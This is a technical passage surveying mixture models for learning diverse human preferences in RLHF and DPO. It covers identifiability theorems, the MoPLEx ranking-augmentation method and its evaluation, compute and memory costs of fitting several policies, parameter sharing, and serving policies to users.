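Both theorems are correct, and they do not conflict because they make different assumptions about rewards. Zhao and Xia let each type give each item any reward, so knowing how people value A does not help predict how they would value a new item. Fox and colleagues assume that rewards depend linearly on known features. Suppose that A contains one unit of humor, that B and C contain none, and that each type's reward is proportional to humor. If a response with two units replaces A, every type's reward for it is twice its reward for A, and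 the share who choose it over B and C is 67.7% in population one and 62.0% in population two. Changing the amount of humor therefore distinguishes the two populations, which rankings of A, B and C cannot do, however many are collected.

A neural reward model falls somewhere between these assumptions because it can transfer what it learns from one response to another, but its features are unknown in advance and change during training. Neither theorem establishes whether types can be identified from a given chatbot dataset.

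The $2K-1$ condition is also a worst-case result. It means that some sets of types cannot be recovered, and the example works only because everyone values B and C equally. For $m \ge 6$ items, Zhao and colleagues proved generic identifiability for up to $\lfloor(m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types, which is two types with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten. They divided the items into three groups and applied Allman, Matias and Rhodes's theorem to the rankings within each group. They also proved that rankings of four items are always enough for two types.

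The Irish example described earlier has four voting blocs and five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that this combination fails the strict condition, and five candidates are too few for the generic guarantee. A different set of blocs could therefore fit the exit poll equally well, although nobody has shown that one does.

| Each annotator provides | Assumption about rewards | What the data determine |
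|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Linear in known, varied features | Everything except types that cancel out |
| One choice among three responses | Linear in known, varied features | All types and mixture weights |
| One choice among at most three of a fixed set of responses | Any reward for each response | Not always even two types |
| One ranking of the same $m$ responses | Any reward for each response | Not always $K$ types if $m\le2K-1$ |
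| $2\lceil\log_2K\rceil+1$ comparisons, the same for everyone | Any choice probability for each comparison | Almost every set of $K$ types |

An example from Li and colleagues shows why linked comparisons can replace longer rankings. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D and half in the order B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the data look the same as if the orders were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The shorter rankings don't show whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Two comparisons by the same annotator, A with B and C with D, would show this.

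Li and colleagues also tested the condition by simulation. Each response was a list of $K$ integers, and type $k$ ranked responses by the $k$-th integer. With pairs of responses and three or four types, EM sorted comparisons by type no better than chance, even with 100,000 of them. Longer rankings raised the accuracy. A single comparison contains little information, but if the integers are independent, a model that knew the types exactly would still do better than chance, sorting 58% of comparisons correctly with three types and 47% with four. EM therefore evidently failed to learn the types. This result is consistent with non-identifiability, but a local optimum could also have caused it.

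### Adding responses that nobody ranked

MoPLEx lengthens rankings without asking annotators for more work. The base model generates extra responses to each prompt, and the algorithm places them, in no particular order, below all the responses that the annotator ranked. If $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the original responses from best to worst, the probability of a ranking under type $k$ becomes

$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{e^{r_k(x,y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m}e^{r_k(x,y_l)}+G_k},$$

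where $G_k$ is the sum of $e^{r_k(x,y)}$ over the generated responses. A gradient-based shortcut estimates most of these scores.

Li and colleagues used ranking models, each trained on one UltraFeedback criterion, to test the premise that people would rank the generated responses last. More than 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places. By these scores, the premise is wrong for up to 19% of the generated responses. The test involved no human judges.

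Even if the premise were always true, placing generated responses last in every ranking would add no information about the annotators. If two populations produce the same distribution of original rankings, as in the example with A, B and C, adding the same kind of responses at the bottom leaves the two distributions identical. Li and colleagues' proof that augmentation makes the mixture identifiable assumes that generated responses can appear at any rank, but the training data always place them last. The proof also has a gap, because in one of its two cases they assume that some rows of a matrix are combinations of others and then conclude that all the rows are independent.

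Augmentation may still improve training by giving every policy examples of weaker text to avoid. On Persona, a dataset of comparisons by simulated people, Li and colleagues fitted 12 types and varied the length of the augmented rankings. The models ordered pairs of responses correctly 59.6% of the time with 12 responses per ranking, 65.1% with 20, 76.4% with 26 and 76.8% with 32. The biggest increase came between 20 and 26 responses, and the $2K-1$ condition stops ruling out 12 types at 24. But the threshold probably doesn't explain the increase, because accuracy was also 76.7% with 16 types and 26 responses, a combination that the condition rules out.

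### How well MoPLEx sorts rankings

The main test used UltraFeedback, in which four responses to each prompt are ranked separately on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues kept prompts whose rankings differed across these criteria, treated each criterion as a type, and trained on 3,612 rankings with the language model Qwen-3-0.6B. Persona supplied 1,905 training comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. The table shows how often each method assigned a test ranking to the right cluster.

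| Method | UltraFeedback (chance: 25%) | Persona (chance: 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

The gap on UltraFeedback is large, but it may not be a fair comparison of the algorithms. EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF rely on annotator identifiers, but each item in this dataset contains only a prompt, its responses and one ranking. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether the two methods could combine several rankings by one simulated annotator, or even the six pairs within a single ranking. If they had to classify each pair separately, no method could have exceeded 50% accuracy with four equally common types, because a comparison has only two outcomes, which can be matched to at most two types. Grouping, say, 20 rankings by the same criterion into one simulated annotator would have tested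 the methods under the conditions they were designed for.

The same argument applies to MoPLEx's accuracy of 57.1% on Persona. With 12 equally common profiles, a single comparison allows an accuracy of at most 2/12, or about 17%, if the prompts and responses are unrelated to the profile. The generated responses can't raise this limit because the base model has no information about the annotator, so the higher accuracy suggests that the prompts or the original responses reveal the profile. A method could then sort comparisons partly by topic or style. If the prompts reveal the profile, they also violate the assumption that prompts don't depend on type.

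Li and colleagues also removed parts of MoPLEx one at a time and measured how well the remaining model ordered pairs of responses in UltraFeedback:

| Model | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| Pairwise comparisons instead of whole rankings | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One Plackett-Luce model instead of a mixture | 65.5% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.6% |
| EM-DPO | 59.3% |
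| Plain DPO | 58.2% |

These results don't support the claim that pairwise comparisons are the main obstacle. The pairwise variant of MoPLEx lost only 3.4 points and beat EM-DPO by 12.3. The variant without generated responses did almost as well, although its rankings of four responses are much too short for four types under the $2K-1$ condition. Even the single model beat EM-DPO by 6.2 points, so a good part of MoPLEx's advantage does not come from finding types.

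The scoring method may also exaggerate the benefit of a mixture. According to the appendix, the evaluation infers the type of each test ranking and then uses that type's model to predict the ranking. If the inference uses the test ranking itself, the model is chosen using the answer it is supposed to predict. Four models that ordered the responses at random would get 75% of pairs right on average if the evaluation always used the one that agreed best with the ranking. A single model can't benefit from this selection, and neither can a mixture of nearly identical models.

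Testing generated text avoids this problem. Li and colleagues had the trained models answer the test prompts and scored the answers with a reward model trained on the true rankings for each criterion. MoPLEx's answers beat the top-ranked response in the dataset 58% of the time, 7 points more than the single-model baselines and 4.3 points more than the pairwise mixtures. The lead over the pairwise mixtures is much smaller than the 44-point gap in clustering accuracy on UltraFeedback.

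## The cost of fitting K language models

MoPLEx adds generated responses to each ranking, so scoring the ranking takes more compute. Compute is also a concern for simpler mixtures, because every round of EM has to score and train K language models.

### Counting the work in one round

Suppose there are N comparisons of two responses each. The unit of cost here is one forward pass, in which a model reads a prompt and a response and computes the response's log-probability. Training on a response costs about three units, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass. The parts of mixture DPO with soft assignment then cost:

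- **E-step:** K policies score 2N responses, which takes 2KN units.
- **M-step:** K policies each train on 2N responses, which takes 6KN units for one pass through the data.
- **Reference model:** it scores 2N responses, but only once. The reference model never changes, so the developer can store its log-probabilities and reuse them in every round.

Over T rounds, the total is $2N(1+4KT)$. With four types and five rounds, this comes to 162N units. One pass of plain DPO takes 8N, so the mixture takes about 20 times as much compute.

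Hard assignment cuts the M-step by a factor of K, from 6KN units to 6N, but leaves the E-step at 2KN. With four types, a round takes 14N units instead of 32N, an overall factor of 2.3. If the M-step makes a single pass through the data, the overall factor can't exceed 4 for any K. It gets closer to K when the policies train longer between E-steps. With four types and three passes per round, it is 3.1.

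With soft assignment, the developer can still get part of this saving by skipping comparisons that have almost no weight. For example, if each annotator makes 20 comparisons, and the two equally common types choose a long response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, about 77% of annotators have a responsibility below 1% for one of the types. If the developer leaves them out of that type's training, each comparison trains 1.23 policies on average instead of two, and the fitted models barely change.

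### Memory for four types

Memory depends mainly on how many parameters the developer trains. The figures below are arithmetic for a model with 7 billion parameters and K = 4, under these assumptions:

- A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes.
- A trainable parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps.
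- Each adapter has 40 million parameters, which is typical of a small LoRA adapter for a model of this size.
- Each reward head is one linear layer on 4,096 features.
- The developer has already stored the reference model's scores.
- The totals exclude activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients. These grow with batch size and text length.

| Arrangement | Trainable parameters | Training memory | Storage afterwards | Forward-pass units per response per round |
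|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four full copies, trained together | 28 billion | 448 GB | 56 GB | 16 |
| Four full copies, trained in turn | 7 billion at a time | 112 GB | 56 GB | 16 |
| Four adapters on one frozen model | 160 million | 17 GB | 14.3 GB | 12 |
| Four reward heads on a trained encoder | 7 billion | 112 GB | 14 GB | 4 |
| Four reward heads on a frozen encoder | 16,000 | 14 GB | 14 GB | Almost 0 after the first pass |

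Adapters save far more memory than time. Each adapter changes the calculation throughout the network, so every policy still needs its own pass through all the layers. Adapters save time only by skipping the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the training computation.

Reward heads save time because all four types share one pass through the encoder. If the encoder is frozen, the developer can run it once, store the features and fit the heads on those. But reward heads only score text, so a developer who wants four policies must still run reinforcement learning four times.

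Policies can share an encoder too. In one version of Mix-DPO, Bohne and colleagues did this and gave each type its own output layer. An output layer is much larger than a reward head because it scores every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features, it has about 131 million weights, more than three times as many as the adapter assumed here.

### What the experiments took

For EM-DPO with Mistral 7B, Chidambaram and colleagues reported that each DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. It is unclear whether a run trains one policy or all four. The earlier estimate of five hours for five rounds assumed one policy per run, which would total 40 GPU-hours. If each run trains all four, the five rounds would take 75 minutes, or 10 GPU-hours.

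The other settings suggest a run trains one policy. With 48,000 comparisons and a batch size of 4, one pass takes 12,000 updates. Training all four policies in 15 minutes would require 53 updates per second, implausibly fast for a model of this size. Even training one would require 13 per second, so the batch size probably applies to each GPU. One pass would then take 1,500 updates of 0.6 seconds each.

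Chidambaram and colleagues say that memory grows linearly with K and computation at least linearly, because a mixture with more types may also need more rounds to converge. Choosing K takes further computation. A developer who tries every value from 2 to 6 trains 20 policies per round across the five fits, five times as many as a single fit with K = 4.

Li and colleagues' MoPLEx runs were much smaller. They used a model with 0.6 billion parameters on one A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. Training took 7.3 hours on UltraFeedback and 7.2 on Persona. Generating the extra responses took another 1.1 and 1.3 hours, or 13% and 15% of the total.

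### MoPLEx's shortcut

Scoring a ranking of m responses with a mixture of K policies takes Km forward passes. With 12 policies and 26 responses, that is 312 passes for one prompt. MoPLEx runs each policy on only a few responses, called anchors, and estimates the other scores. This reduces the number of passes to Ka, where a is the number of anchors.

The estimate uses input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the entrance to the network. Looking these up costs almost nothing. Let $h(x,y)$ be the embeddings of a prompt and response. The algorithm picks $a$ anchors at random and, for each anchor $y_i$, computes the exact score $r(x,y_i)$ and its gradient $g_i$ with respect to the embeddings. The gradient tells how the score would respond to a small change in the input. The estimated score of another response $y_j$ is then

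$$\hat r(x,y_j)=\frac1a\sum_{i=1}^{a}\Big[r(x,y_i)+g_i\cdot\big(h(x,y_j)-h(x,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion around each anchor, averaged over the anchors. When two responses differ in length, the calculation stops at the end of the shorter one, so the rest of the longer response doesn't affect the estimate.

The estimated scores enter the Plackett-Luce probabilities in both the E-step and the M-step, but only the anchors pass gradients back to the policy. The algorithm draws new anchors at every iteration, so each response eventually serves as an anchor.

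With two anchors, Li and colleagues cut run time by a factor of up to 2 and memory by a factor of up to 3. These savings are smaller than the number of forward passes suggests. Exact training ran out of memory with more than 20 responses, and with 20 responses, two anchors need only a tenth as many forward passes. Some of the memory and computation doesn't shrink with the number of anchors, such as the memory for the model itself, and each anchor also needs a backward pass to compute $g_i$.

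The largest savings also reduced accuracy. On Persona, with 26 responses per ranking, the mixture ordered 63.8% of pairs correctly with two anchors, 72.4% with four and 76.4% with six. With six anchors and 32 responses, MoPLEx beat the best exact model, which used 20 responses, by 4.6%, while taking 1.6 times less run time and 1.9 times less memory. The exact model therefore scored 72% or 73%, compared with 65.1% for MoPLEx with six anchors and the same 20 responses. The shortcut seems to lose accuracy at a given length but regain it by making longer rankings practical. On UltraFeedback, the shortcut halved memory use with a negligible loss of accuracy, scoring 75.0% against 75.6% for exact scores.

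Li and colleagues describe the approximation error as less than 5%, but this figure is the mean squared relative error, and the typical relative error is its square root. For the most distant responses they tested, whose embeddings differed from the anchor's by 20–25%, the mean squared error on UltraFeedback was 4.0–4.8%, depending on the model, so the typical error was 20–22%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the typical error was 22–23%. For the closest responses, it was about 3%.

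An error of 22% can reverse the ranking of two responses. If their scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the first is preferred with probability 0.60. Underestimating the first score by 22% lowers that probability to 0.49. Averaging over several anchors reduces such errors if they are partly independent, which may be why accuracy improved with more anchors. Li and colleagues checked the approximation on models with up to 34 billion parameters, but they trained mixtures only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

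The shortcut helps little with ordinary comparisons, which have only two responses to score. It mainly offsets computation that MoPLEx adds. With 12 types, scoring an original pair takes 24 forward passes, while scoring the augmented ranking takes 72 even with six anchors.

### What types gain and lose by sharing parameters

Sharing parameters also changes what each type's model can learn. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that groups have much in common even when they disagree. Two groups may want different styles of explanation but both prefer correct answers.

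*SharedRep-RLHF* gives the groups a common layer on top of a frozen language model. If $\psi(x,y)$ is the list of $d$ features from the frozen model, group k's reward is

$$r_k(x,y)=\psi(x,y)^\top B\,w_k.$$

All groups share the matrix $B$, whose $q$ columns each define a trait that people might value. Each group $k$ has its own $q$ weights, $w_k$. In the film-review experiment, the reward model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 features, and $q$ was 2, so a minority needed only two weights of its own instead of 768.

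Mukherjee and colleagues support this with a lemma in which every group's error bound shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, however small the group is. The lemma can't be right as stated, because a group with no comparisons would get the same bound even though its weights could be anything. The proof bounds an error summed over all comparisons, then treats the result as a bound for each group separately, although each comparison tests only its own group's weights. A weaker version of the argument still holds. Everyone's data can determine the common traits, so a group's own data only has to determine its weights, of which there are far fewer.

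The experiments compared the two designs using two simulated groups with known group labels. In the film-review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the grade-school mathematics task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, with the other 80% going to brevity for the majority and to elaborate step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score for the final policy's answers.

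| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate rewards | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared layer helped whenever the minority was 10% of the population or less. In mathematics it did worse than separate rewards at 15% and 20%, perhaps because a group with enough data loses more from the restriction than it gains from the others' comparisons. But the mathematics scores for separate rewards don't rise steadily with the minority's share, so chance differences between training runs may explain the reversal.

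In a mixture with hidden types, sharing also limits how far the types can separate. A head can only reweight the features it receives. If those features don't capture humor, no head can reward it, and the E-step can't group annotators by their taste for it. A small $q$ limits the types further. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, each group's weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so with $q=2$ every group's reward is a weighted average of the same two reward functions. That is enough for two groups, but four types would all have to lie on the line between those two functions. Adapters are less restrictive because they can change the features as well as how the model uses them.

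There is little direct evidence on how much sharing a network reduces the separation between mixture components. In Mix-DPO's review-writing test, the scores from three heads on one network differed about as much as those from three separate models. In MiCRo, linear heads on a frozen reward model were enough to separate opposed criteria such as clarity and creativity. Sharing most of the network therefore seems a reasonable default when a type is rare or memory is limited, as long as the shared features cover what the types disagree about.

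### Serving the right policy to each user

After training, the developer has to store the K policies and choose one for each user. Under the earlier assumptions, an adapter takes 80 MB and a full copy takes 14 GB. For 12 types, the adapters add about 1 GB to the base model, while full copies take 168 GB. Li and colleagues used adapters that were larger relative to the base model, which increased the parameter count by 13.5% for four types and 40.5% for 12. At that rate, 30 types would double the model's size.

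A server can keep the frozen model in memory and apply whichever adapter a request needs, so generating an answer takes little more computation than with a single policy. To choose the adapter for a new user who has made five comparisons, the E-step has to score ten responses with four policies and the reference model, which takes 50 forward passes. This computation is small and happens only once per user. The user's effort in making the comparisons is the greater burden. In the two-type example, five comparisons identified the right type for 84% of annotators, and 20 comparisons did so for 97%.

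The gating network that Bohne and colleagues suggest requires less from the user, and the developer can retrain it without changing the policies. But it works only if the available information about the user predicts what they want.

When a user's type remains uncertain, serving can become K times as expensive. The best response to uncertainty, as in the earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, is to maximize the average of the types' rewards, weighted by the user's responsibilities $\gamma_k$. For policies trained with DPO from the same reference model and with the same $\beta$, the solution is

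$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\gamma_k}.$$

Combining the K policies exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. A practical approximation combines their probabilities one token at a time, but all K policies have to run for every token. Picking one policy at random for each answer, with the responsibilities as probabilities, requires running only that policy, but the user sometimes gets an answer meant for another type of user.

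Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the choice by training a single merged policy for users of unknown type. They start with equal weights on the K types and train one policy on all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the annotator's responsibilities and the current type weights. They then compute each type's regret, the expected reward of that type's own policy minus that of the merged policy, and give types with higher regret more weight in the next iteration. The first phase took about an hour and each later iteration about 15 minutes, so the 20 iterations in their settings would take about six hours. Merging the policies can therefore take as long as training them, but afterwards the server needs only one model.

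On the opinion-poll data, the worst-served type had a regret of 1.73 under the merged policy, 3.18 under plain DPO and 3.54 when the server picked one of the four policies at random. On the personality data, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets use the implicit rewards of EM-DPO's own policies, so they show how well the merged policy compromises between the fitted types. Whether real users would be more satisfied depends on how well those types match what people want.
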